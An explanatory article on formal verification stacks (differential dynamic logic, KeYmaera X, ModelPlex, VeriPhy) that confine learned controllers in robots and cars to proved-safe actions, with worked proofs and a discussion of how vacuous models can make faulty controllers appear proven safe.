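# Logical safety stacks for autonomous cyber-physical systems: what they prove when a learned controller is in charge

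## What is claimed when control error is said to be zero?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls physical motion, such as a robot, car, train or aircraft. A logical safety stack is a chain of proofs and runtime checks that keeps the machine within actions proved safe, whatever program proposes them. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) claims that such a stack reduces one kind of error to zero, even when the program in charge has learned its behaviour. Claims of zero error are unusual in safety engineering, and what this one means depends on exactly which errors it counts.

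### Controller, plant and control loop

Every cyber-physical system has a controller, the software that picks the next action, and a plant, the physical part of the system and its surroundings. The plant changes continuously, and engineers describe it with differential equations, which give the rate at which position, speed and similar quantities change at each instant. The controller works in steps, as programs do. Models that combine the two kinds of change are called hybrid systems.

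The controller and plant form a loop. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller chooses an action, the actuators (motors, brakes, control surfaces) carry it out, and the plant moves briefly until the next measurement. Suppose a car approaches a parked lorry at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Ten times a second, its controller chooses between braking at that rate and accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. If the car accelerates for another tenth of a second, it covers about 2 metres and then needs a little over 41 to stop, so it must start more than 43.2 metres from the lorry. At 43 metres, braking is therefore safe, but accelerating makes a collision unavoidable nearly four seconds before it happens.

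### Why testing does not settle the matter

The obvious way to find out whether a controller decides well is to try it. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The lower figure is easy to reproduce. If every mile carries a probability p of a fatal crash, a fleet completes n miles without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n must be large enough that this probability falls to 0.05 when p is 1.09 in 100 million. That takes about 275 million miles, the figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study. If a fatal crash occurs during those miles, the required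 distance grows.

Ten years on, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven about that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for its human-driver benchmark. These are the company's own figures, but the American car insurers' research institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile in a smaller sample, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. So there is now road evidence about average injury rates, and it is good. Clubic notes that Waymo still has not driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. The evidence also comes from cars already in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could demonstrate before release.

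An average also doesn't show what a controller will do in any particular state. Position and speed are real numbers, so a car has infinitely many possible states, and Platzer points out that even an endless series of experiments would not try every action in every state. The slides for Platzer's accompanying talk include a stronger result from 2007, that an algorithm that can only evaluate the motion at chosen points cannot decide in general whether the motion ever enters a forbidden region, even with some tolerance for error. The motion could always enter the region briefly between those points, and ruling that out requires knowing something about the equations.

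Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe AI for CPS*, argue that unless a probabilistic answer is good enough, the analysis should cover every possible outcome, since a disturbance with a 5 per cent probability may well occur on a long drive. Engineers generally use a different definition of safety. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as risk below the level that society tolerates, and treats the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe as a common misconception. Commercial jets do extremely well by that standard. At the 2022 rate, a person could fly every day for some 25,000 years before meeting a fatal accident, but the risk is still not zero. A proof can reach zero because it concerns a mathematical model, and a statement about a model can hold without exception.

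### Controllers that learn

A learning-enabled controller takes some or all of its decisions from a trained model or a learning algorithm. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that grew out of a US National Science Foundation programme on the safety of such systems, treats control and robotics as the area where the need for safe operation is most evident. In a self-driving car, the learned part can be at several levels of control. Fulton and Platzer list these from top to bottom as a route planner, a layer that decides whether to change lanes or negotiate an intersection, local motion planning, and the software that sets the actuators. Cars also use machine learning to recognise what the cameras see, but that is part of sensing rather than control.

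Platzer's paper centres on reinforcement learning. The algorithm tries an action, observes what follows, collects a numerical reward, and raises the probability of actions that have tended to turn out well. This produces a policy, or control law, that maps observed states to actions. Fulton and Platzer define the problem using a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the next state after each action, or the probability of each next state where the outcome is uncertain. The algorithm does not need to know the transition function. It needs only some way to execute actions and observe the results, for instance in a simulator, so the method is very widely applicable. However, it has few guarantees. Theorems exist for finitely many states, on the assumption that what happened after an action is a fair guide to what will happen next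 time, but the continuous states of a car are much harder to handle. Because the algorithm learns by trial and error, it must also experience collisions to learn about them, and then work out which earlier action was responsible. In the lorry example, the bad decision came nearly forty decisions before the impact.

### Platzer's claim and its wording

Platzer makes the claim in the closing section of his paper, an invited survey. He writes that the "safety-relevant control error is provably reduced to zero" and credits the stack for this. In the same sentence, he says this holds only if one assumes "bounded deviations in sensing", meaning that measured values never differ from the true ones by more than some known amount. Just before this, he writes that the guarantees on the controls side are strong "even in the presence of learning".

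Platzer claims less about practice. He writes that the efficacy of the logical approach has been demonstrated throughout "on small scale", and he cites a single paper, by Brandon Bohrer and colleagues, on ground robots that follow waypoints. The word "provably" is therefore justified by mathematics, and by Platzer's own account there was little evidence from running machines.

Platzer does not define "safety-relevant control error", and the phrase occurs only once. The reading that best fits the rest of the paper is that such an error is the execution of a control action that has not been proved safe. In his design, an unverified controller may propose any action, but the stack checks each proposal before the machine acts on it and rejects those that fail. The learned controller may still make bad proposals, but the claim is that none of them reaches the brakes or the motors.

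"Control error" could also be read more broadly, to include any collision that follows from the controller's actions. That would make Platzer's claim much stronger, but also false, because an action can be proved safe in a model and still end in a collision if the model is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that the learned policy is provably safe if the physical behaviour "was modeled adequately", a condition the narrow reading does not need.

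A stack that allows only actions proved safe will reject some harmless actions along with the dangerous ones, because an action that lacks a proof of safety need not cause an accident. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to warn pilots of impending collisions, illustrates this. It takes its advice from large tables produced by optimising over a probabilistic model. Platzer's slides report a comparison of those tables with the advice proved safe. The tables gave safe advice in 97.7 per cent of about 648.6 billion states, which left some 15 billion counterexamples. In one of these, the advice leads to a collision unless a later advisory corrects it. But Platzer also calls this safety criterion conservative, and he and his colleagues went on to a milder one that accepts advice as long as a later advisory can still avert the collision.

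Control engineers also use "error" to mean tracking error, the gap between the value a controller aims at and the value the plant reaches. A car with its cruise control set to 20 metres per second that drifts to 19.6 has a tracking error of 0.4 metres per second, and may still be safe. The safety stack does not guarantee that this gap will be removed or that the system will perform well. A delivery robot that takes an hour to complete a ten-minute route has no safety-relevant control error if every action it executes is among those proved safe.

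Accidents can have causes other than the controller's actions, such as a broken part or another driver's mistake. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* looked at 45 serious crashes, and the one that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault came from a mechanical failure, not the driving software. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

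### Four sources of failure

Even when the machine works as built and other drivers behave properly, a car can hit the lorry for quite different reasons. Suppose the car is again 43 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20 metres per second.

The controller may make a wrong decision, such as accelerating when it should not, even when the sensors and equations are right. Platzer's claim concerns this failure and, on the narrow reading, no other.

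The model of the physics may be wrong. Suppose the road is icy and the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared instead of 5. The car now needs 100 metres to stop. It brakes 43 metres from the lorry, as the proof allows, and hits it with a safety-relevant control error of zero. Platzer says that if all the assumptions of a model are completely wrong, no amount of analysis will make the system safe, and one would need "magic".

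A sensor reading can also be wrong. If the sensor reports 43 metres when the true distance is 38, braking that would be safe at the reported distance comes too late. Designers who know that the sensor can be out by as much as 5 metres can require the car to brake earlier, which is the point of Platzer's condition. He thinks the harder part is establishing, with little room for doubt, that such a bound holds for a real sensor. Cameras raise a harder problem than an error in metres. Fulton and Platzer wrote in 2018 that formally specifying correct perception was still an open problem.

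The last possibility is a wrong specification, where the proved property is not the one that people wanted. Suppose the designers proved that the car never touches an obstacle ahead of it. If the car brakes hard and stops short of a lorry, but the van behind runs into it, the proved property still holds. Platzer's sentence contains no condition about this, and it could hardly contain one, since a proof establishes the property that somebody wrote down, not whether it was the right property to prove.

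### The three layers

The stack consists of three tools based on differential dynamic logic. Engineers use KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs, to prove that a model of the system is safe, and in the process they find the conditions under which each action is permissible. ModelPlex turns the proved model, including those conditions, into monitors, which are formulas that the running system can check, each with a proof that it is correct. VeriPhy then compiles the monitored controller to machine code for ordinary processors while preserving the safety theorem. Its output is a sandbox, a verified program that accepts suggested actions from an untrusted controller and executes only those that pass the monitors' checks.

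Platzer pairs each tool with a use in reinforcement learning:

| Tool | Contribution to the proof | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | identifies the safe actions in the model | learning optimises the choice among actions |
| ModelPlex | carries safety from the model to the implementation | the monitors supply a safe reward signal |
| VeriPhy | carries safety from the monitored sandbox to the executable | the sandbox gives learning a place to experiment |

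The pairing works because the proved model deliberately leaves open which of the safe actions the machine takes. The proof does not require the best action, so a learning algorithm can search for it. The monitors also flag bad actions immediately, so the algorithm can learn from them without waiting for a crash and working out which action caused it. Platzer nevertheless advises keeping the monitors on after deployment, even for an algorithm trained with them, because learning algorithms are hard to implement in a provably correct way.

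## How is a controller proved safe before it runs?

Every later layer of the stack depends on a theorem that engineers prove before the machine moves. They write the controller and the plant as a single program, express the safety requirement as a formula, and prove it in KeYmaera X. For a simple machine, the proof fits on a page, and working through it by hand shows which facts about the machine the guarantee relies on.

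### Writing a machine as a program

The notation is hybrid programs, a small programming language with built-in differential equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) defines most of its constructs, and the papers on the stack add one that assigns a variable an arbitrary value.

| Program | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|
| x := e | x takes the value of the expression e at once |
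| x := ∗ | x takes any real value whatever |
| ?Q | the run goes on if Q is true, and is discarded if Q is false |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | x changes at the rate f(x) for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | either α or β runs |
| α; β | α runs, then β |
| α∗ | α runs any number of times, including none |

A run that fails the test ?Q is excluded from the machine's possible behaviors rather than treated as a crash, so a test placed after an arbitrary choice restricts that choice. For example, v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V picks any speed from 0 to V. Tests can also express if-then-else as a choice between a branch that begins with ?Q and one that begins with ?¬Q.

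Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for claims about such programs. It adds two operators, called modalities, to ordinary formulas about real numbers. The box formula [α]P, used to express safety, is true in a state if P holds after every run of α that starts there. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one such run, which expresses that something is achievable, such as a robot reaching its goal. A formula is valid if it is true in every state, that is, for all values of its variables.

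The standard safety claim has the form

precondition → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe

In words, the formula means that if the precondition holds at the start, the machine ends in a safe state however often the controller acts and the plant moves. This covers the whole journey, because the differential equation and the loop may each stop after any length of time, so every instant of the motion is the end of some run. A car that hit a lorry partway through would therefore violate the claim, even if it later reached a safe position. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses the same form for a vehicle that follows waypoints under Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving.

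### A robot in a corridor

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses the running example of a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle. The robot is at distance d from the obstacle and moves at speed v, with a top speed of V. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds, and a clock t measures the time since it last ran.

```
d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0  →  [(ctrl; plant)∗] d ≥ 0

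ctrl   ≡  (drive ∪ stop); t := 0
drive  ≡  ?d ≥ εV; v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V
stop   ≡  v := 0
plant  ≡  {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}
```

The controller may always stop. It may drive only if the distance d is at least εV, where ε is the reaction time, and then it may pick any speed v up to V. In the plant's equations, d shrinks at the rate v as the clock t advances. The condition t ≤ ε means that the controller must choose again within the reaction time.

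The test d ≥ εV is the guard. At top speed the robot covers εV before the controller can act again, so it needs at least that much room. The robot in the experiments has a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a control cycle of up to 0.22 seconds, so the guard requires 5.5 centimetres. Suppose the robot starts 75 centimetres from a wall and drives towards it at top speed, with every cycle lasting 0.22 seconds. After twelve cycles it has 9 centimetres left and may still drive. After the thirteenth it has 3.5 centimetres left, and the only permitted action is to stop.

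A single run like this doesn't show that other runs are safe. A general proof needs a loop invariant, a condition J such that the precondition implies J, one round of ctrl; plant preserves J, and J implies safety. By induction, the robot is then safe after any number of rounds. Here we can use d ≥ 0 as J. V and ε never change, so the assumptions about them hold in every round. Since the precondition contains d ≥ 0 and the safety condition is d ≥ 0, we only have to prove that each round preserves it.

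In dL, a claim holds for every run of α ∪ β exactly when it holds for every run of α and every run of β. The proof can therefore treat stopping and driving separately. If the robot stops, v is 0, so the distance does not change and d ≥ 0 remains true.

If it drives, the distance does shrink, and d ≥ 0 alone is too little to show that it never falls below zero. The proof needs an invariant of the differential equation as well, and Bohrer and colleagues use

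d ≥ v(ε − t)

The right-hand side, v(ε − t), is the distance the robot may still cover before the next decision. When the motion begins, t is 0, so the condition is d ≥ vε. It holds because the guard ensures d ≥ εV and the chosen v is at most V. While the robot moves, v is constant and t grows by one second per second, so both sides change at the rate −v and the inequality stays true. Since t never exceeds ε and v is never negative, v(ε − t) is at least zero, and therefore d is too.

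The theorem holds for any non-negative values of V and ε, not just 25 centimetres and 0.22 seconds, so it also covers a faster robot or a slower processor, with the guard adjusted accordingly.

The argument also does not require solving the differential equation. Solving it would be easy here, since the distance after t seconds is the starting distance minus vt. But Platzer calls that approach hopeless for "serious" differential equations, whose solutions often cannot be expressed in real arithmetic. Comparing rates of change, a technique known as differential invariants, requires only the equation itself.

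### A car that cannot stop at once

The corridor model lets the controller set the speed instantly. Bohrer and colleagues justify this by the robot's low speed relative to its braking power. A car needs a model with inertia, in which the controller sets the acceleration and the speed follows. Fulton and Platzer give one for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. At each decision the car either accelerates at A or brakes at B, and it may have to wait up to T seconds for the next decision. A disturbance, which the controller does not choose, adds to whatever acceleration it asked for. If the disturbance can be as large as D, the car may accelerate only when the room ahead is greater than

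vT + (A + D)T²/2 + (v + (A + D)T)² / (2(B − D))

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it can react. The last is the distance it then needs to brake from the higher speed it has reached by then. Without a disturbance, this is the same calculation that gave 43.2 metres for the car and the lorry. The table gives the result for a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, brake at 5, and react within half a second.

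| | No disturbance | Disturbance up to 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in half a second | 5.25 m | 5.375 m |
| Speed after half a second | 11 m/s | 11.5 m/s |
| Braking distance from that speed | 12.1 m | about 16.5 m |
| Room needed to accelerate | 17.35 m | about 21.9 m |
| Room needed to brake at once | 10 m | 12.5 m |

A disturbance of 1 metre per second squared is roughly what a 10 per cent downhill gradient adds. It barely changes how far the car travels in half a second. Almost all of the extra 4.5 metres comes from braking, because the car starts to brake at a higher speed and its brakes in effect deliver only 4 metres per second squared.

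The safety condition itself could serve as the loop invariant for the robot, but not for the car. A car one metre short of the obstacle and travelling at 10 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. The invariant has to be the stronger condition that the distance to the obstacle exceeds the braking distance, v²/(2(B − D)). Fulton and Platzer require the starting state to meet this condition too, so the theorem does not cover a car that is already too close when the controller is switched on.

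Braking preserves the invariant for a reason similar to the robot's. As the car brakes, the room ahead shrinks at the rate v. The braking distance shrinks at least as fast, because the real deceleration is never less than B − D. So if the room starts out greater than the braking distance, it stays greater. The guard on acceleration ensures that the invariant still holds after half a second of speeding up, even under the maximum disturbance.

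### The choices that the proof leaves open

Both models allow the controller more than one action. In open space the robot may drive at any permitted speed or stop, and the car may accelerate or brake. Logicians call this nondeterminism. Platzer says it can represent things that nobody can predict, such as what the car in front will do. It also lets engineers deliberately leave out details of their own controller. A real controller's choice may depend on gear, engine speed and passenger comfort, and a proof covering all of these would be far harder than one that considers only whether the car speeds up or slows down.

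A control envelope is a controller model that is vague in this way but allows only actions that meet stated conditions. Because the box covers every run, a theorem about the envelope also covers any controller whose runs all lie within it. The theorem therefore applies both to a neural network that has learned to cruise at 17 centimetres per second and to an untrained one that picks speeds at random, provided that each keeps to the guard and the speed limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so nobody has to redo it when the network's weights change. It also doesn't show that a given network stays within the envelope, so the monitors have to check this while the network runs.

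How much freedom a learner gets depends on how generously the engineers wrote the envelope. The robot's guard uses the top speed, whatever speed the controller has in mind. At 4 centimetres from the wall, creeping forward at 10 centimetres per second would use up only 2.2 centimetres before the next decision, but the model forbids it. The remedy is to test the distance after choosing the speed:

v := ∗; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V ∧ d ≥ εv)

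The proof still holds because the only fact it uses from the guard is that d ≥ vε at the start of the motion. The car's envelope is even narrower, with only two accelerations, and its existing guard would also support a wider one. If the car can safely accelerate at A for half a second, it can safely use any acceleration between full braking and A, since A is the worst case. A learning algorithm could then optimise for comfort or fuel, which it can hardly do when it can choose only full acceleration or full braking.

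A wider envelope must always be proved safe, but narrowing one needs no further proof because adding a test only removes runs and cannot create an unsafe one. Too many tests, however, can leave a model with no runs at all, which makes it "safe" only because it has no runs that could be unsafe.

### What a failed proof reveals

Engineers don't usually know the right guards when they start. Suppose they had written the robot's drive branch with no guard at all, only v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V. The proof would run as above until the start of the motion, where it would leave this to show:

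d ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v ≤ V → d ≥ vε

This is false. At 1 centimetre from the wall and a speed of 25 centimetres per second, the left side is true, but vε is 5.5 centimetres, which is more than the distance to the wall. The unprovable remainder also shows what the model is missing, which is a test that d is at least vε before the robot may drive. A failed proof attempt can therefore provide both a counterexample and the repair.

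For example, the car program printed in Fulton and Platzer's paper has an error in its guard on acceleration, which leaves out the obstacle's position and compares the braking distance with the car's position. If the obstacle is at 1,000 metres and the car is at 985, travelling at 10 metres per second with no disturbance, the printed guard permits acceleration because 990.25 is greater than 12.1. But the car has only 15 metres of room and needs more than 17.35. This is surely a misprint, since the runtime check on the next page includes the obstacle. A reader can easily miss the error, but nobody could complete a proof with the faulty guard in place.

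Sometimes a claim is not valid because its precondition assumes too little. Platzer's textbook uses the example of a ball dropped from a height H, which is claimed to stay always between the ground and H. The claim fails if the precondition specifies only the starting height, because the ball could then have been thrown upwards, gravity could be negative, or the ball could leave the ground faster than it landed. Platzer adds assumptions that rule out these cases, including, for simplicity, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

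Even then, a proof that uses "between 0 and H" as its loop invariant fails, for a different reason. The invariant allows states that a ball dropped from H never reaches, such as being halfway up and rising so fast that it will go above H. Platzer's invariant excludes these states by tying the ball's speed v to its height x with the equation 2gx = 2gH − v², where g is gravity. This is the conservation of energy, and because v² cannot be negative, it keeps x at or below H. When a proof fails, the machine may be unsafe or the author may have chosen too weak an invariant, and it takes some understanding of the physics to tell which.

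### Why there is no time limit

The proof is an induction over rounds, so it takes the same effort whether the robot drives for a minute or a year. Many other tools compute an enclosure, a region certain to contain all possible motions, and extend it step by step up to a fixed time. They can handle complicated equations without being given an invariant, but their guarantees end at the last step.

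Two figures indicate the scale of the difference. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 competition problem about predator and prey populations where the aim was to cover only 3.64 units of time. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026), the longest enclosure took 134,888 steps, for the Robertson problem, a standard set of equations.

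### KeYmaera X and what one has to trust

A hand proof of the corridor robot is easy to check, but proofs about real designs are long, and an unnoticed mistake in one would invalidate the guarantee. KeYmaera X therefore separates finding a proof from accepting it. According to Platzer's 2019 account, its soundness-critical core has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The core contains the axioms of dL, such as the one that splits a choice into its two branches, and a mechanism for substituting specific programs and formulas into them. Everything else is outside the core, including proof search, invariant generation, the user interface and Bellerophon, a language for writing proof scripts. A proof found by these parts is accepted only if the core can derive each step from the axioms.

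Errors outside the core can therefore waste effort without making a false theorem pass. For example, Kabra and colleagues ran into a bug that stopped KeYmaera X from applying a legitimate rule to goals of a certain shape, and the proof script avoided it by introducing the fact that 1 = 1.

The axioms might themselves be wrong, but the evidence that they are right is unusually good. Researchers have proved in both Isabelle/HOL and Coq, two general-purpose proof assistants developed by other groups, that dL's proof calculus is sound, meaning that it yields only valid formulas. Bohrer and colleagues then used the Isabelle/HOL work to build an independent checker for finished KeYmaera X proofs. It can recheck proofs of around 200,000 steps, and takes 6.5 seconds for the robot example. With this check, an error in KeYmaera X's core would go unnoticed only if Isabelle/HOL also failed.

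The weak point of a dL proof is its arithmetic. Every proof ends in statements about real numbers, such as that d ≥ εV and v ≤ V together imply d ≥ vε. KeYmaera X passes these statements to outside programs, Mathematica or Z3, and normally trusts their answers. The independent checker's guarantee also assumes that all the arithmetic is true. Some methods produce a checkable proof of the arithmetic, but Platzer reports that they work only on small or medium-sized problems. An algorithm can in principle decide any such statement, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists".

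Qian and Platzer wrote a checker in Lean 4, another proof assistant, for the enclosures that three established tools compute, and tested it on 17 results. It certified all 8 from a tool called Ariadne and rejected all 9 from the other two. A rejection does not prove that an enclosure is wrong, but following up the rejections led them to soundness bugs in both tools. They confirmed the bugs by constructing other problems for which the tools' enclosures were wrong. They also wrote a version of the checker for KeYmaera X. On the shortest Robertson run, it took 459 seconds to check the first 10 steps, while the Lean checker took 103 seconds to check all 10,001. Qian and Platzer attribute the difference mainly to KeYmaera X's lack of fast arithmetic on concrete numbers. Proofs like the robot's, which use letters in place of numbers and have no time steps, do not have this particular problem.

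### The work left to people

No algorithm can decide every formula of the form precondition → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe, so Fulton and Platzer conclude that developers have to construct the proofs by combining manual effort with heuristics. Platzer cites theorems showing that the invariants needed to prove a valid safety formula can always be written in dL. If an invariant is also a statement of real arithmetic, dL can prove or disprove any claim that a differential equation preserves it. Checking a proposed invariant is therefore mostly mechanical, though the arithmetic can take a lot of computation, and the hard part is finding the invariant. Bohrer and colleagues report from experience that, for models like the corridor robot, the proof is typically automatic once somebody has supplied the invariants.

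In a related approach, control engineers often design a controller around a control barrier function, a quantity that is non-negative in safe states and that the controller can always keep from dropping below zero. A car's room ahead minus its braking distance is one example. Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, point out that the safety of such a controller depends on the function having this property, which engineers often do not verify. They derive rules for proving it in dL. These rules make it possible to check many candidate functions with the prover, but someone still has to propose them.

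Language models can now do some of that. Kabra and colleagues had GPT-5, a model from 2025, write proof scripts for KeYmaera X. The model analyses the problem and proposes a script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. The team tested this on five problems, including a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction and the cooling of a nuclear plant, and allowed each one eight runs and 24 dollars' worth of calls to the model. GPT-5 solved all five. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none, and GPT-5 solved only two when it got the full record of its earlier attempts instead of a summary. The team reports anecdotally that the cooling problem once took a human expert three days. Each of two batches of GPT-5 runs found a proof for it in under fifty minutes.

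In one of the five, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers, but it can release animals only at unpredictable intervals. Between releases, the populations follow nonlinear equations with an equilibrium at which neither changes. If the department tops both populations up to that level, they stay there however long the next interval lasts. GPT-5 found this strategy, stated the matching loop invariant and turned them into a 49-line script.

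The team also had the system work out control envelopes, including the conditions under which a safe strategy exists. It solved four of five problems on a budget of ten dollars each, while the only earlier tool general enough to try them solved none. Five problems that the researchers picked themselves are too few to show how often this would succeed on an industrial design. But relying on a language model here carries little risk beyond wasted money, because the core rejects wrong proofs.

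This protection does not cover the step before the proof, when someone translates a description of the machine into a hybrid program. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) examines how to automate that step for problems of motion.

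## Can the proof succeed and the controller still be unsafe or useless?

KeYmaera X accepts any correct proof, even one about a bad model. The formula [α]safe is true when every run of α ends in a safe state, so whoever writes α can make the formula true by leaving out the runs that end in a crash. Hardly anyone does this on purpose. It usually happens when someone adds a test or a condition on the motion that seems reasonable but excludes those runs.

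### Leaving the crash out of the model

Suppose we replace the corridor robot's controller with one that always drives at top speed, and we add the condition d ≥ 0 to the plant because a robot cannot pass through a wall.

```
ctrl   ≡  v := V; t := 0
plant  ≡  {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ d ≥ 0}
```

The safety formula, with its old precondition and d ≥ 0 as the requirement, is still valid. The proof is now very short, because the controller never changes d and the motion can continue only while d ≥ 0. A real robot that starts 75 centimetres from the wall at 25 centimetres per second reaches it after three seconds and keeps driving, but in the model time stops when the robot reaches the wall.

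A test can have the same effect. Suppose we restore the original plant and the guarded drive branch, but delete the branch that lets the robot stop. After thirteen full cycles at top speed, the robot has 3.5 centimetres left and the guard fails, so the model contains no fourteenth cycle. The theorem holds because every run ends before the robot can hit the wall. A real robot may keep moving when its program has no permitted action, and if it keeps its last speed, it reaches the wall 0.14 seconds later.

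Platzer's *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* (2013) gives an example of a trivial proof that hides a real fault in the controller. A ping-pong ball must stay between the ground and a height of 5, and a paddle reverses its direction when it is between 4 and 5. To make sure that the controller never misses this moment, Platzer restricts the ball's motion to heights of at most 5. The formula then becomes trivially valid, because the model leaves out any motion above 5. When he adds that motion back as a second differential equation, the formula turns out to be false, because the controller can hit the ball twice in a row and the second hit sends it upwards again. Platzer repairs the fault by letting the paddle hit the ball only when it isn't already falling.

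In *Reactions & Delays*, Platzer treats conditions that physics enforces, such as the ball staying above the ground, as justifiable and conditions added for the controller's benefit as questionable. This rule is useful, but it does not settle the robot's case, because walls do stop robots. The mistake is using the safety requirement itself as the condition on the motion, which leaves nothing to prove.

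### Obstacles that move out of the way

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) analyses two errors that are harder to spot. In each round of the paper's model, the environment places an obstacle, an untrusted controller requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either approves the request or brakes. Then the car moves.

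They call the first error an exploiting controller. The safety controller checks only whether full acceleration for one cycle would take the car past the obstacle, not whether the car could then stop in time. In their example, a car stands 1 metre from an obstacle. The cycle lasts one second, the maximum acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the maximum braking is 3 metres per second squared. Full acceleration would cover exactly 1 metre, so the safety controller approves a request to accelerate at 1.8 metres per second squared. A second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 1.8 metres per second, but it needs 0.54 metres to stop. Yet KeYmaera X proves that the car never passes the obstacle.

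The fault is in how the model treats the environment. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears immediately in front of the bumper, so the model tests that the obstacle is at least one braking distance away. This is reasonable when an obstacle first appears, but the model repeats the test in every round. After the bad decision, the test discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was, leaving only runs in which the obstacle has jumped at least 0.44 metres further away.

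As a remedy, Selvaraj and colleagues add a second formula to be proved alongside the safety theorem. For all values of the variables,

ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩ e = e₁

Here ζ is the loop invariant, s is the state of the car, e is the obstacle's present position, and R describes the moves that the environment must always be free to make. For the car, R includes the obstacle staying put and moving further away. The invariant in the faulty proof required only that the car had not passed the obstacle, which makes the new formula false. If we strengthen the invariant to require at least the braking distance between the car and the obstacle, the new formula becomes true, but the safety proof fails because the controller does not preserve the stronger invariant, so the faulty controller can no longer pass. A corrected controller, which leaves enough room to brake after accelerating, passes with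 the stronger invariant.

In the second error, an unchallenged controller, the model assumes that the untrusted controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. Together with the assumption about obstacles, this keeps the car safe whatever the safety controller does, so the same faulty safety controller passes again. The car can also never move, because the model starts it at rest, where its braking distance is zero.

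Selvaraj and colleagues check for this error by deleting the safety controller from the model. If the invariant still holds, the proof has shown nothing about that controller. The proof obligation is therefore that some run breaks the invariant without the safety controller. Proving that the model has at least one safe run doesn't expose the error, because the model has many. Deleting the controller also catches the corridor robot that drives into the wall, since d ≥ 0 holds there with no controller at all.

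In a longer version, *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) applied both checks to an existing model of the European Train Control System, and the model passed. They also discuss a simpler precaution, letting the environment do nothing (written env ∪ ?true). This would have exposed the exploiting controller, but they warn that other models may need more complicated defaults, which can contain mistakes of their own. Monitoring the running car would not have helped either, because by the time a monitor detected that the obstacle was closer than the model assumed, the safety controller would already have approved the fatal acceleration.

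Both checks have gaps. A person has to choose R, and the R chosen for the car does not include an obstacle that moves closer. The second check requires only one run in which the controller matters, so the assumptions may still exclude most situations where the controller is needed. Both checks also take the differential equations and the safety requirement as given, so a model that overestimates how well the car brakes on a real road can pass them.

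### The robot that never moves

If the corridor robot's controller consists only of v := 0, the robot never moves. The safety theorem is true because the model includes every run and none of them reaches the wall, but the robot is useless.

Platzer (2014), in *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes safety, which must hold under all circumstances, from liveness, which means that the system reaches a given goal. In dL, we can state a simple liveness property of the robot with the diamond operator:

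d = 75 → ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩ d ≤ 10

This means that from 75 centimetres away, some run brings the robot within 10 centimetres of the wall. It is false for the robot that only stops, but true for the original robot if V and ε are greater than zero and εV is at most 75 centimetres. With a larger εV, the guard would forbid driving from the start. The safety theorem holds without either condition, so it also covers a robot whose top speed is zero.

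However, the diamond shows only that the envelope allows the robot to arrive. A particular controller inside the envelope may still keep the robot standing still for ever. Guaranteeing arrival requires a proof about the controller's own choices, which Bohrer and colleagues later provided for robots that follow waypoints.

Permissiveness is a different property. One envelope is more permissive than another if it allows every action the other allows, plus more in some states. For the robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a cycle of 0.22 seconds, three safe envelopes compare as follows.

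| Envelope | Speeds allowed at 20 cm | Speeds allowed at 4 cm |
|---|---|---|
| stop only | 0 | 0 |
| drive if d ≥ εV | 0 to 25 cm/s | 0 |
| drive if d ≥ εv | 0 to 25 cm/s | 0 to about 18 cm/s |

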